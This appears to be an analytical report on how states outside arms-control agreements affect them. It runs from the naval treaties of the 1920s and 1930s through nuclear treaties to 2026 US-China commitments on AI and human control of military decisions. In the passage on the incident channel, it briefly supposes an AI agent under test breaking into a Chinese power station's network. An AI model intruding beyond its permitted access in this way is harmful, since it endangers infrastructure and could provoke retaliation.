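In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. Britain and the United States could each have a battle fleet of equal size, Japan one about three-fifths as large, and France and Italy about a third as large each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty did not cap the number of smaller warships, and Engvig writes in *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic* that the five navies concentrated more on cruisers, carriers and submarines as a result.

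Germany was outside the naval treaty. The peace treaty of 1919 limited its largest new warships to 10,000 tons, and in 1929 it began building "pocket battleships" of roughly that size. France had no ship that could both catch and fight one. A newspaper report, *Pocket Battleships*, says the French cabinet decided to go ahead with a much larger ship, the Dunkerque, because Germany was building a third pocket battleship. Italy, France's rival in the Mediterranean, laid down two 35,000-ton battleships in 1934. The French and Italian ships fitted within the two countries' unused tonnage, so the build-up could spread from Germany to two members without breaking the naval treaty.

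In London in 1930 the same five governments tried to limit smaller warships too. France and Italy could not settle their differences and stayed out of that part of the treaty, which therefore bound only three navies. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* set these limits, in tons:

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |
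| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Britain had now accepted limits while two navies in the Mediterranean had not. The negotiators therefore added Article 21, which became known as the escalator clause. An *escalator clause* lets a party exceed its limits if an outsider builds beyond a stated point, but Article 21 left that point to each government's judgement. It worked like this:

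1. A party decides that new building by an outsider has materially affected its security.
2. It tells the other two how much more it needs, in which category of ship, and why. It may then go ahead.
3. The others may make a proportionate increase in the same category, and all three consult.

The third step kept the balance among the members, but it also meant that an outsider in Europe could cause a navy in the Pacific to grow.

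### How governments used the escalator clause

Britain invoked Article 21 on 15 July 1936. The Hokitika Guardian's *Naval Strength* (1936) reports that Britain planned to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers on top of its 150,000. The New Zealand Herald's editorial *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) points to more than 70 submarines that European countries had laid down or planned. Britain was also short of destroyers because it had built most of them at the end of the First World War. Between 1933 and 1935, 117 of them reached the end of their term, with only 27 replacements due.

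The United States said it would "very reluctantly" keep the same amount. Japan's proportionate share was about 28,000 tons. According to another newspaper report, *Old Naval Vessels*, Japan chose to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines. But Britain had asked for destroyers, and the clause let the others increase only the category the first party had named.

American officials solved this by suggesting that Japan itself invoke the clause. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that Japan was ready to do so in December 1936. Japan cited the needs of national defence "in the present international situation" and did not mention any country outside the agreement. The Americans replied that Japan was the "sole judge" of its own security.

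Submarines in Europe led Britain to keep destroyers, which gave Japan an opening to keep submarines. The New Zealand editorial writer suspected that the real reason for the American and Japanese increases was their rivalry with each other, not Britain's decision. The stakes were small, because the ships were old and the limits applied to the tonnage each navy had on 31 December 1936, the day that part of the treaty expired. The episode is better evidence of how one signatory's increase can spread to others than of whether an escalator clause can preserve a treaty.

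### A clause that needed proof

Japan wanted naval equality with Britain and the United States. It gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a new conference in London. Britain, France and the United States then signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* without Japan, which became the main outsider. They gave up limiting how many ships each country could have and limited the size of ships and guns instead.

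The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any of the five Washington powers failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose. On the website Navy General Board, the historian Matthew Wright explains that this came too late for Britain, which had to order the guns for its 1937 ships by late 1936. Britain therefore built five battleships with 14-inch guns, while the United States was able to switch its new ships to 16-inch guns.

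Raising the 35,000-ton limit on battleships was harder. Article 25 let a party depart from the limit if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the treaty's rules. The party first had to notify the others, consult them and wait three months. Unlike the 1930 clause, Article 25 depended on what the outsider had done, which someone had to establish.

Nobody could prove that Japan was exceeding the limit, because it refused to say what it was building. In March 1938 Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (Hull, 1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship over the limit. He first wanted to use a different article, but agreed to use Article 25 in a later telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*. To get around the lack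 of proof, he proposed that the three governments accept the reports they had received, since Japan's refusal to give information left them no alternative.

The reports were right. Japan had laid down the first of its Yamato-class battleships in November 1937, and each would displace well over 60,000 tons. Wright notes that Britain and the United States expected at least 43,000. Japan was already building these ships when, according to *Navy Strength*, its naval circles told the press that a weaker navy had to keep its plans secret and that Japan would be compelled to build bigger ships if others did.

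The three members were also worried about different outsiders. The United States was worried about Japan and wanted no upper limit. France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit. Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that French officials feared abandoning the limit would encourage other navies on the continent to build. British officials thought any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. Britain also had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union, which obliged it to announce its plans.

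Britain, France and the United States agreed on a battleship limit of 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938. Hansard (1938), the record of the British parliament, shows that this was more than Britain wanted but the lowest figure all three would accept. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany, whose own treaty with Britain followed the same rules, signed a matching protocol that day. A Japanese programme had therefore raised the size of battleship that Germany could build. But the escalator clause still left the members with a common limit, when the United States would have preferred none, and that limit lasted until war broke out in Europe 14 months later.

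### Britain and Germany, 1935

Germany's treaty with Britain began with an exchange of letters in June 1935. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs to the German Ambassador* (1935) limits the German fleet to 35% of the British Commonwealth's tonnage. Germany could have up to 45% of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, or up to 100% if it first gave notice and discussed the matter.

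France had more reason than Britain to fear Germany on land, but it had no part in the agreement. Germany promised to keep to the ratio whatever other powers built, although "abnormal and exceptional" construction elsewhere would entitle it to ask Britain to re-examine the situation. British building against another rival, however, would still raise Germany's limit. If Britain built 100,000 tons of warships to face Japan, Germany could build up to 35,000 tons, a maximum pass-through of 0.35, and France would have those ships in a neighbour's navy.

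Germany ended the 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement because it no longer expected peace with Britain, or at least no longer wanted to limit its navy to keep that peace. Countries outside the agreement did not cause its end. In April 1939, just after Britain promised to help defend Poland, the German Government (1939) denounced the agreement in a memorandum that complained of a British policy of "encirclement" and of hostility in the English press. The memorandum did not mention any other country's shipbuilding, even though the 1935 letters would have given Germany an argument on that ground.

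### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the most successful agreement that left out nuclear rivals. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water or in space. France, which already had the bomb, refused to join, and so did China, which tested its first bomb a year later. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but none of the original parties left the treaty.

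The 1963 test ban treaty probably survived China's atmospheric tests mainly because it permitted tests underground. The United States and the Soviet Union later carried out more than a thousand of these, so either could make up any disadvantage from a Chinese test in the atmosphere. They also already knew far more about nuclear weapons than China did. Any party could also leave on three months' notice if events connected with the treaty endangered its supreme interests. That wording easily covers a build-up by an outsider, but no party has ever used the clause.

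France and China never signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but both eventually followed its central rule by moving their nuclear tests underground. The treaty does not fully explain the change. Fallout from French tests had made France unpopular in the Pacific, and Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973. States outside an agreement seldom come to follow its limits when those limits apply to capabilities.

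The price of this success was that the treaty did little to slow the arms race between its own members.

### Ceilings for two superpowers

From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit their long-range missiles, and later their warheads. Negotiators treated the other arsenals as marginal. According to Sood, the two together owned 99% of the world's roughly 65,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s, and about 90% of the 13,000 that remained in 2022.

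On those rounded figures, everyone else's weapons rose from about 650 to 1,300, while the superpowers' fell from more than 64,000 to fewer than 12,000. If the superpowers had made no cuts, 1,300 weapons would have been only 2% of the total. So the outsiders' share grew mostly because arms control between the superpowers had worked. Any agreement that reduces what its members have is likely to have the same effect, because each cut makes the outsiders matter more.

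For years, the Soviet Union wanted arms agreements to count British and French missiles against the American total, since all of them would be aimed at it in a war. It dropped the demand in the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It could accept their exclusion because it had thousands of warheads of its own.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only a token defence against missiles, so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. The United States left in 2002 because it wanted defences against states such as North Korea and Iran, neither of which had a missile that could reach the American mainland. Even such weak outsiders could lead Washington to withdraw, because the treaty prohibited the defences it wanted to build against them. American leaders also no longer thought of Russia as an enemy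 and believed they could annoy it without serious consequences. Sood writes that the withdrawal left Russia uncertain about the old model of arms control.

### Why the INF Treaty ended

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. China was not bound by the treaty and built many such missiles. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a party.

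The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Sood attributes the withdrawal to Russian violations and China's growing missile forces.

The United States cited a Russian violation as its main legal ground for leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, but the other NATO members accepted the accusation in December 2018. When the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, it said it would stay if Russia destroyed the missiles, but Russia did not.

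The timing also suggests that China alone was not enough to cause the US withdrawal. China had been building up these missiles since the 1990s, and three American presidents had kept the United States in the treaty. But Donald Trump mentioned China as well as Russia when he first announced in October 2018 that he would leave. The US Army later sent one of its new ground-based launchers to the Philippines, where its obvious use would be against China.

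Both reasons were probably real. Russia's violation gave the United States legal grounds to withdraw and the support of its allies. China's missiles made the treaty less valuable to Washington, so it had less reason to spend years trying to save it. Nobody can say whether the United States would have stayed if Russia had complied.

China was never likely to join the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries to adopt the treaty's ban, and none with a significant missile force did. Russia shared the American worry about countries outside the treaty, and had complained that several of its neighbours were acquiring the banned missiles. To join, China would have had to destroy most of its missiles, while the United States would have given up none that it then had, because the treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft.

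### New START and the demand for three-way talks

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty to cap their nuclear arsenals. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits.

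The treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 was therefore expected, but the two governments still had to decide whether to keep to its limits. Vladimir Putin had offered to do so for one more year. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Trump declined and called for a new treaty, and that American officials said they wanted talks that included China.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that a deal that ignored China's build-up, which he said Russia was supporting, would leave America and its allies less safe (Fortune, 2026). *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (AFP, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, also blamed "serial Russian violations" and faults in the treaty itself. Washington again had complaints about both its treaty partner, Russia, and an outsider, China.

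China had about 600 warheads, triple its total about six years earlier but still fewer than half of what New START let the United States and Russia each deploy. Even at that rate of growth, China could not have caught up during a one-year extension, so extending the treaty would have put the United States at little disadvantage against it. Refusing the extension also carried a risk. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads to its existing missiles faster than the United States could, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

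Three-way talks also face obstacles. eNCA's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (2026) reports that China has refused to join "at this stage" and that Russia wants Britain and France included. The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, thus each want to include the other's friends. Even if everyone joined, three states would still face the deadlock over parity that arises when each wants to match the other two combined.

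American and Russian negotiators agreed in Abu Dhabi in February that new talks should start soon. Later that month, according to AFP's *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue* (2026), an American official met the Russian delegation in Geneva and planned to meet the Chinese the next day, after "preparatory" meetings in Washington. These talks were bilateral. Trump tried and failed to bring China into negotiations during his first term. *What comes after New START?*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, advises Washington to discuss subjects that matter to Beijing and Moscow this time, including ones it will find uncomfortable.

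### Limits that India and Pakistan never signed

In South Asia, concern about a rival outside the agreement has mostly kept states from agreeing to limit their capabilities. Einhorn and Sidhu describe India's objection that limits with Pakistan alone would narrow its options against China, an objection India held before it had a nuclear arsenal. In 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, Pakistan proposed at the United Nations that South Asia become a zone free of nuclear weapons. Over the next two decades it suggested that the two countries jointly renounce nuclear weapons, inspect each other's facilities, ban tests and give up ballistic missiles. India accepted none of these proposals, each of which would have bound India and Pakistan equally without restricting China.

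Pakistan also offered to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 if India did. The treaty recognises only states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. China had first tested one just over two years before that cutoff, so the treaty let China keep its weapons but would have required India to do without. India called this discriminatory and refused to sign. Pakistan's signature therefore depended on India's, which in turn depended on China giving up a privilege it was not going to surrender.

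After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Pakistan proposed a "strategic restraint regime" that combined restraint in nuclear weapons and missiles, a balance of conventional forces, and a process for settling disputes, above all the one over Kashmir. India turned this down too, but China was only one reason. A conventional balance would have removed India's main military advantage over Pakistan, and India does not want to negotiate over Kashmir in return for arms control. It would probably have refused even if China had posed no threat.

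A government also risks little by proposing something it expects the other side to reject. A better test of both countries would be a limit that doesn't affect India's balance with China. For example, India and Pakistan could ban nuclear missiles with ranges under 100 km, which would be of little use to India against China. Pakistan would be the more likely to object, because it would have to give up its Nasr missiles. China's presence explains why India refuses general limits, but not why India and Pakistan have agreed on no limits at all.

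### The deadlock over fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are called fissile materials. A treaty to stop producing them for weapons would cap every arsenal without counting warheads. The UN General Assembly called for one in 1993, and in 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a mandate to negotiate it. The conference has held negotiations for only a few weeks, in 1998.

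Since 2009, Pakistan has blocked negotiations on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. It objects that banning only future production would preserve India's advantage in existing stocks, and it wants the treaty to cover those too. Pakistan's position hardened after the United States and other suppliers opened civilian nuclear trade with India, which freed India's own uranium for bombs.

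India says it supports a worldwide, verifiable ban on future production of fissile material for weapons. It has not offered to stop in the meantime, and a halt with Pakistan alone would leave China out. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer produce this material, but China has made no public commitment to stop. From 1999 to 2003 China itself held up the talks by insisting that the conference also discuss weapons in space, because it was worried about American missile defences.

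Here each state in the chain waits for concessions from the next, much as Einhorn and Sidhu described. A single treaty that included everyone was supposed to solve this, but the conference's consensus rule gave every state in the chain a veto.

Pakistan may also have blocked the talks simply to gain time. It was expanding its arsenal quickly, and every year of delay let it produce more material. If that is the real reason, it could drop its objection once it has enough, whatever India and China do.

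### An agreement that needed no third state

The promise by India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities is a counterexample. Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed it in December 1988, after years of rumours that India might bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The two governments have exchanged lists of these facilities every year since 1992, through the Kargil war of 1999 and again in January 2002, when their armies were facing each other across the border.

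This behavioural rule leaves India no weaker against China. It also does not require equality, since the two lists can differ in length. Breaking the promise would be dangerous because an attack on a reactor could spread radiation over a wide area, possibly including the attacker's own territory, and the victim could retaliate in kind.

The agreement is modest, with no inspections and no limits on what either country can build. Each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. During the fighting of May 2025, a rumour spread that India had struck a Pakistani nuclear site in the Kirana Hills. The Indian air force denied it.

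Behavioural rules can also fail without an outsider causing it. Sood describes how measures that India and China agreed on after 1988 kept their border calm for many years. Stand-offs then became more frequent, and in 2020 soldiers died there for the first time in 45 years. The 1930 naval treaty required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in safety before sinking it. This rule had no end date, and nearly every naval power came to accept it, including Germany in 1936. But a German submarine torpedoed the liner Athenia without warning on the first day of Britain's war with Germany, and within hours of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its submarines to ignore the rule.

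### Size, growth, type of commitment or bad relations?

| Agreement | What it restricted | Main outsiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Battleships and carriers | Germany | Japan left; limits ended in 1936 |
| London, 1930 | Smaller warships | France, Italy | Members used the escalator clause as the limits expired |
| Anglo-German, 1935 | Size of German fleet | France | Germany renounced it over British policy |
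| London, 1936 | Size of ships and guns | Japan | Members raised the limits; war ended them |
| Test ban, 1963 | Where states test | France, China | Still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile, 1972 | Missile defences | North Korea, Iran | United States left |
| INF, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles | China | United States left after Russian violations |
| Non-attack, 1988 | Attacks on nuclear facilities | None that mattered | Still in force |
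| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads and launchers | China | Expired without a successor |

Whether a party needs the forbidden weapon to deal with the outsider seems to matter more than the outsider's size, which explains little by itself. Britain needed destroyers against European submarines, and the United States wanted missile defences against North Korea, but neither superpower needed open-air nuclear tests to deal with China. North Korea's missile force was tiny when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, whereas the INF Treaty lasted for years even though China had a large missile force.

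The outsider's growth fits the cases better. European submarine programmes, Japan's battleships and China's nuclear build-up each came shortly before a party to an agreement demanded more freedom. As an outsider grows, a fixed limit looks worse every year to the states bound by it, even while the outsider is still behind. But political hostility usually accompanied this growth, so their effects are hard to separate.

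Whether an outsider can strain an agreement at all depends mostly on the type of commitment. Every agreement in the table that an outsider clearly strained was one that limited capabilities. The two that have lasted restrict what states do with nuclear weapons or to nuclear facilities, without limiting the number of weapons. But the submarine rule shows that a behavioural rule can withstand an outsider and still collapse when one of its own parties sees a large enough advantage in breaking it.

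The agreements that failed most completely did so because of relations between the parties. Japan left the naval system because it wanted equality with Britain and the United States, both parties to it. Germany turned against Britain. Russia violated the INF Treaty and suspended New START. In several of these cases, an outsider made the agreement less valuable, and a quarrel between the parties then ended it. A complaint about an outsider can also be an excuse, as Japan's use of the escalator clause suggests.

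Nine agreements are too few for firm conclusions, and they are not a fair sample. Governments sign a limit only when they think they can accept the outsiders' absence, so the cases where outsiders matter most never become treaties. If the table also included the limits that India refused, outsiders would look considerably more important.

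## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and whom does it leave out?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. According to the US government, they also agreed in November 2026 that humans should take part in major military decisions. These are rules about behaviour and promises to communicate, and they don't limit what either country may build. Such commitments have generally lasted better than capability limits when other countries were outside the agreement. The US-China commitments are also thin, and much of what is public about them comes from separate statements by the two governments that don't always match.

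### From Geneva to Lima, 2023–2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no date for a second round.

That September, a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that nearly 100 countries took part and that, under the text, humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed it, but China did not. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both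 governments reported this in much the same words.

So China agreed with the United States alone to something close to what it had just declined in a larger group. The Seoul blueprint was broader, though, covering actions critical to informing a nuclear decision and carrying it out, while the Lima statement covers only the decision. Suppose software combines radar and satellite data, concludes that missiles are on their way and recommends a launch, and a president with six minutes to decide approves it. This would satisfy the Lima statement, because a human made the decision. The Seoul wording would also require people to be involved in working out whether the missiles were real.

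The difference matters most for a country that plans to launch on warning, as China may be preparing to do with Russian help. But the wording may not explain China's choice. Beijing may have disliked a forum that American allies had set up, or may have wanted to give Biden a modest result before he left office.

### Beijing, May 2026

AI came up only briefly when Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, Trump's comments afterwards suggested that they discussed little about AI beyond working together on safety standards. The American trade representative said that they had not discussed chip export controls. China then announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to this.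 The dialogue had no date, and CSIS noted shortly afterwards that Washington had issued no similar statement.

A new American model may have made both governments more interested in rules for AI. Anthropic had given a limited group access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that Chinese officials first suspected hype or an excuse to restrict China's access, then began to worry that American companies would build such tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Her account suggests that China wants rules partly because it is behind in AI.

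Pakistan has at least as much reason to worry as China, since it could face Indian or American cyber tools with far fewer engineers to defend against them. But it has little to offer Washington in return for reassurance. China has powerful models of its own, which is probably why Washington is negotiating with it.

The talks resumed through trade negotiators, an unusual route. A comparison by Fudan University in Shanghai notes that these negotiators were now doing most of the coordination, whereas the first round had been based on diplomacy and scientific exchange. The negotiators met often and already had a working relationship. Fudan expected their role to pull the AI talks towards export controls and the governance of models. Trade officials are a reasonable choice for those subjects, but they don't command missiles or drones, so a military commitment made public through them needs some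 confirmation from people who do.

### Washington, September 2026

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

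The summit produced the most concrete commitments so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. They differ on two small points. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". The White House called the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese called it AI.

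The second difference is mostly about terminology, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems far more capable than people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese statement did not use it. Because the two governments' accounts differ on the name, outsiders should be careful about treating one side's account of a military promise as definitive.

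The incident channel could be quite useful. If an AI agent being tested by an American company broke into a Chinese power station's network, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. A quick warning from Washington could stop them from retaliating. The failed training run in the earlier discussion of sabotage raised the same problem.

A warning helps only if the other side believes it. After the Beijing summit, Trump said that Xi had brought up American cyberattacks in China, and added, "what they do, we do too". Each government knows that the other spies on its networks, so each could suspect that a reported accident was a failed operation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is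 also unclear how serious an incident must be to require an alert, and whether a government must report one that harms only a third country. If the same agent got into an Indian network, India would receive nothing through the channel and would have to rely on its own contacts in Washington. Pakistan would have to rely on its own in Beijing.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries' armed forces were to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications, though China's one-page statement gave few details. A general military hotline could carry a message about a drone or an automated warning system, so the memorandum might matter more for military AI than the dedicated AI channel.

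### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had described the plan nine days earlier. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

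After the meeting, Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without settling on a specific definition.

The military promise comes from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. Lawder and Chiacu quote three versions of it, with different meanings. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". In the third, no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved". The table applies each version literally.

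| Version | Air defences fire automatically at a missile | A drone picks its own target in a battle already under way | Software starts a major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any military decision | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Major military actions | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Launching a major operation | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

The first version is very unlikely to be what the leaders meant. Warships in both navies have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would often be too slow, and neither navy is going to give them up. The third version would restrict almost nothing. No government is known to want software to begin a war by itself, and a general who approved an operation at the start would satisfy the rule even if machines chose every target afterwards.

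If the third version is right, the promise allows most of the military AI seen so far, including target-finding drones in Ukraine and the systems India used to predict where Pakistani guns would be. It would still be worth having because it rules out the most dangerous use, but it would do little to slow the spread of AI in ordinary combat.

Even the word "involved" is vague. It covers both an officer who studies the evidence for ten minutes and one who presses a button every four seconds in response to a green screen. A Pentagon directive dating from 2012 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean that a person approves each strike. The United States may therefore have promised little that its own rules didn't already require.

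China's account is more general and does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control at all times. Xi is calling for cooperation, whereas Bessent described something the two countries had already agreed.

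Bessent may still have reported a real agreement, since official accounts of summits leave a lot out and the promise is close to what China accepted in Lima. Taken literally, human control "always" would also cover military use. But a government that has not announced a rule faces milder consequences for breaking it. Both governments included the Lima nuclear commitment in their own accounts, so it is firmer than the Shenzhen promise, even though the Shenzhen promise covers many more weapons.

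Neither government has described a way to verify the Shenzhen promise, and doing so would be very hard. A drone that needs human approval to fire looks the same as one that doesn't, and a test would show only how the drone behaved that day. The two countries would have to either open their military software to each other, which neither is likely to do, or accept the promise largely on trust.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue set for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour-long meeting that also had to cover trade, farming and Iran, which left little time for experts to compare how they test models. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange or hold a proper session later. Trump and Xi were due to meet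 again in Miami in December.

The United States and China continued to compete on AI. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that competition had nothing to do with the rule on human involvement. He is right that a country can compete and still keep a person involved in the decision, so the agreement gives India no reason to expect less Chinese military AI.

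### Russia was in the room for nuclear weapons but not for AI

Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen on the same day, and the three leaders approved a joint text. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, on the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons, but does not mention AI. The leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

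The three governments could easily have added a sentence on human control of nuclear use. The United States and China had already agreed on one, and Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to its president. They may have left it out because nobody proposed it, or because it didn't belong in a text that also had to cover fuel and international courts. The omission is weak evidence that Russia would refuse such a commitment.

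Russia's omission fits its smaller role in AI than in nuclear weapons. The United States and China lose little by making an AI agreement without Russia, but they can't do the same with nuclear weapons. However, AI can affect nuclear risk without large data centres, for example through early-warning software, and Russia matters as much to that risk as either country.

The nuclear dialogue may achieve little. Reuters reports that it has no timetable and that China still rejects three-way talks on reducing arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said that nobody would be forced to comply.

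### What the other nuclear states have promised

In 2022, two years before the Lima statement, Britain, France and the United States made a pledge that went further. Prepared for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it committed them to keep humans in control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, wording the Seoul blueprint later adopted. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American official, urged China and Russia to match the pledge. China partly did so in Lima, but Russia did not follow China at the time.

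India and Pakistan have rules about who may order a nuclear strike, but they wrote them before military AI was a serious concern. India's 2003 doctrine allows only a political council headed by the prime minister to authorise one. In Pakistan, the decision belongs to a command authority headed by that country's prime minister. As Sahar Khan observed, neither country has shown any support for handing the decision to a machine.

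| State | Nuclear use | Wider military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | Pledged human control in 2022, including over the information behind a decision | Signed a declaration of principles in 2026 |
| Russia | Doctrine reserves the decision to the president | Voted against UN resolutions in 2023 and 2024 |
| India | Doctrine reserves the decision to a political council | Voted against the 2023 resolution and prefers non-binding norms |
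| Pakistan | Command authority decides | Voted for the 2023 resolution and wants binding limits |

In practice, all of these governments already leave the final decision to people. A promise to keep doing so would be easy to make and would change very little. The harder question is how much of the work before that decision they will give to software. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. In such a system, a human is formally in control but depends entirely on sensor data.

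The record at the United Nations is less encouraging, though it's hard to interpret. In December 2024, 159 states voted for a resolution on AI in the military domain, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. A year later the General Assembly passed another, on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia both opposed it. The United States had been asking other states to promise human control of nuclear weapons, so it is very unlikely to have voted no because it wanted machines to control them. Nuclear states tend to resist resolutions in which states without nuclear weapons tell them how to run their arsenals, whatever they think of the substance.

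Military-AI summits have not brought the larger powers together either. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first, in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. Britain and France signed, but the United States and China refused. RBC-Ukraine reports that tension between Washington and its European allies made some delegations hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear binding themselves while their adversaries stay free. He said Russia and China were moving very fast.

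Brekelmans's explanation fits the Netherlands better than China and the United States. Nine months after refusing to sign in A Coruña, the United States announced a similar principle with China, its main rival. Fear of being the only one to hold back can explain why a state wants its rival's promise first, but not why the two then left other countries out. Dislike of large forums, or the appeal of a result that two presidents can announce together, seems a better explanation.

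### India between two groups

Trump has called the United States and China the "G2", including before he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025. The term alarms some Indian commentators. American support is one of India's main advantages in its rivalry with China, and India might get less of it if the two powers managed world affairs between them.

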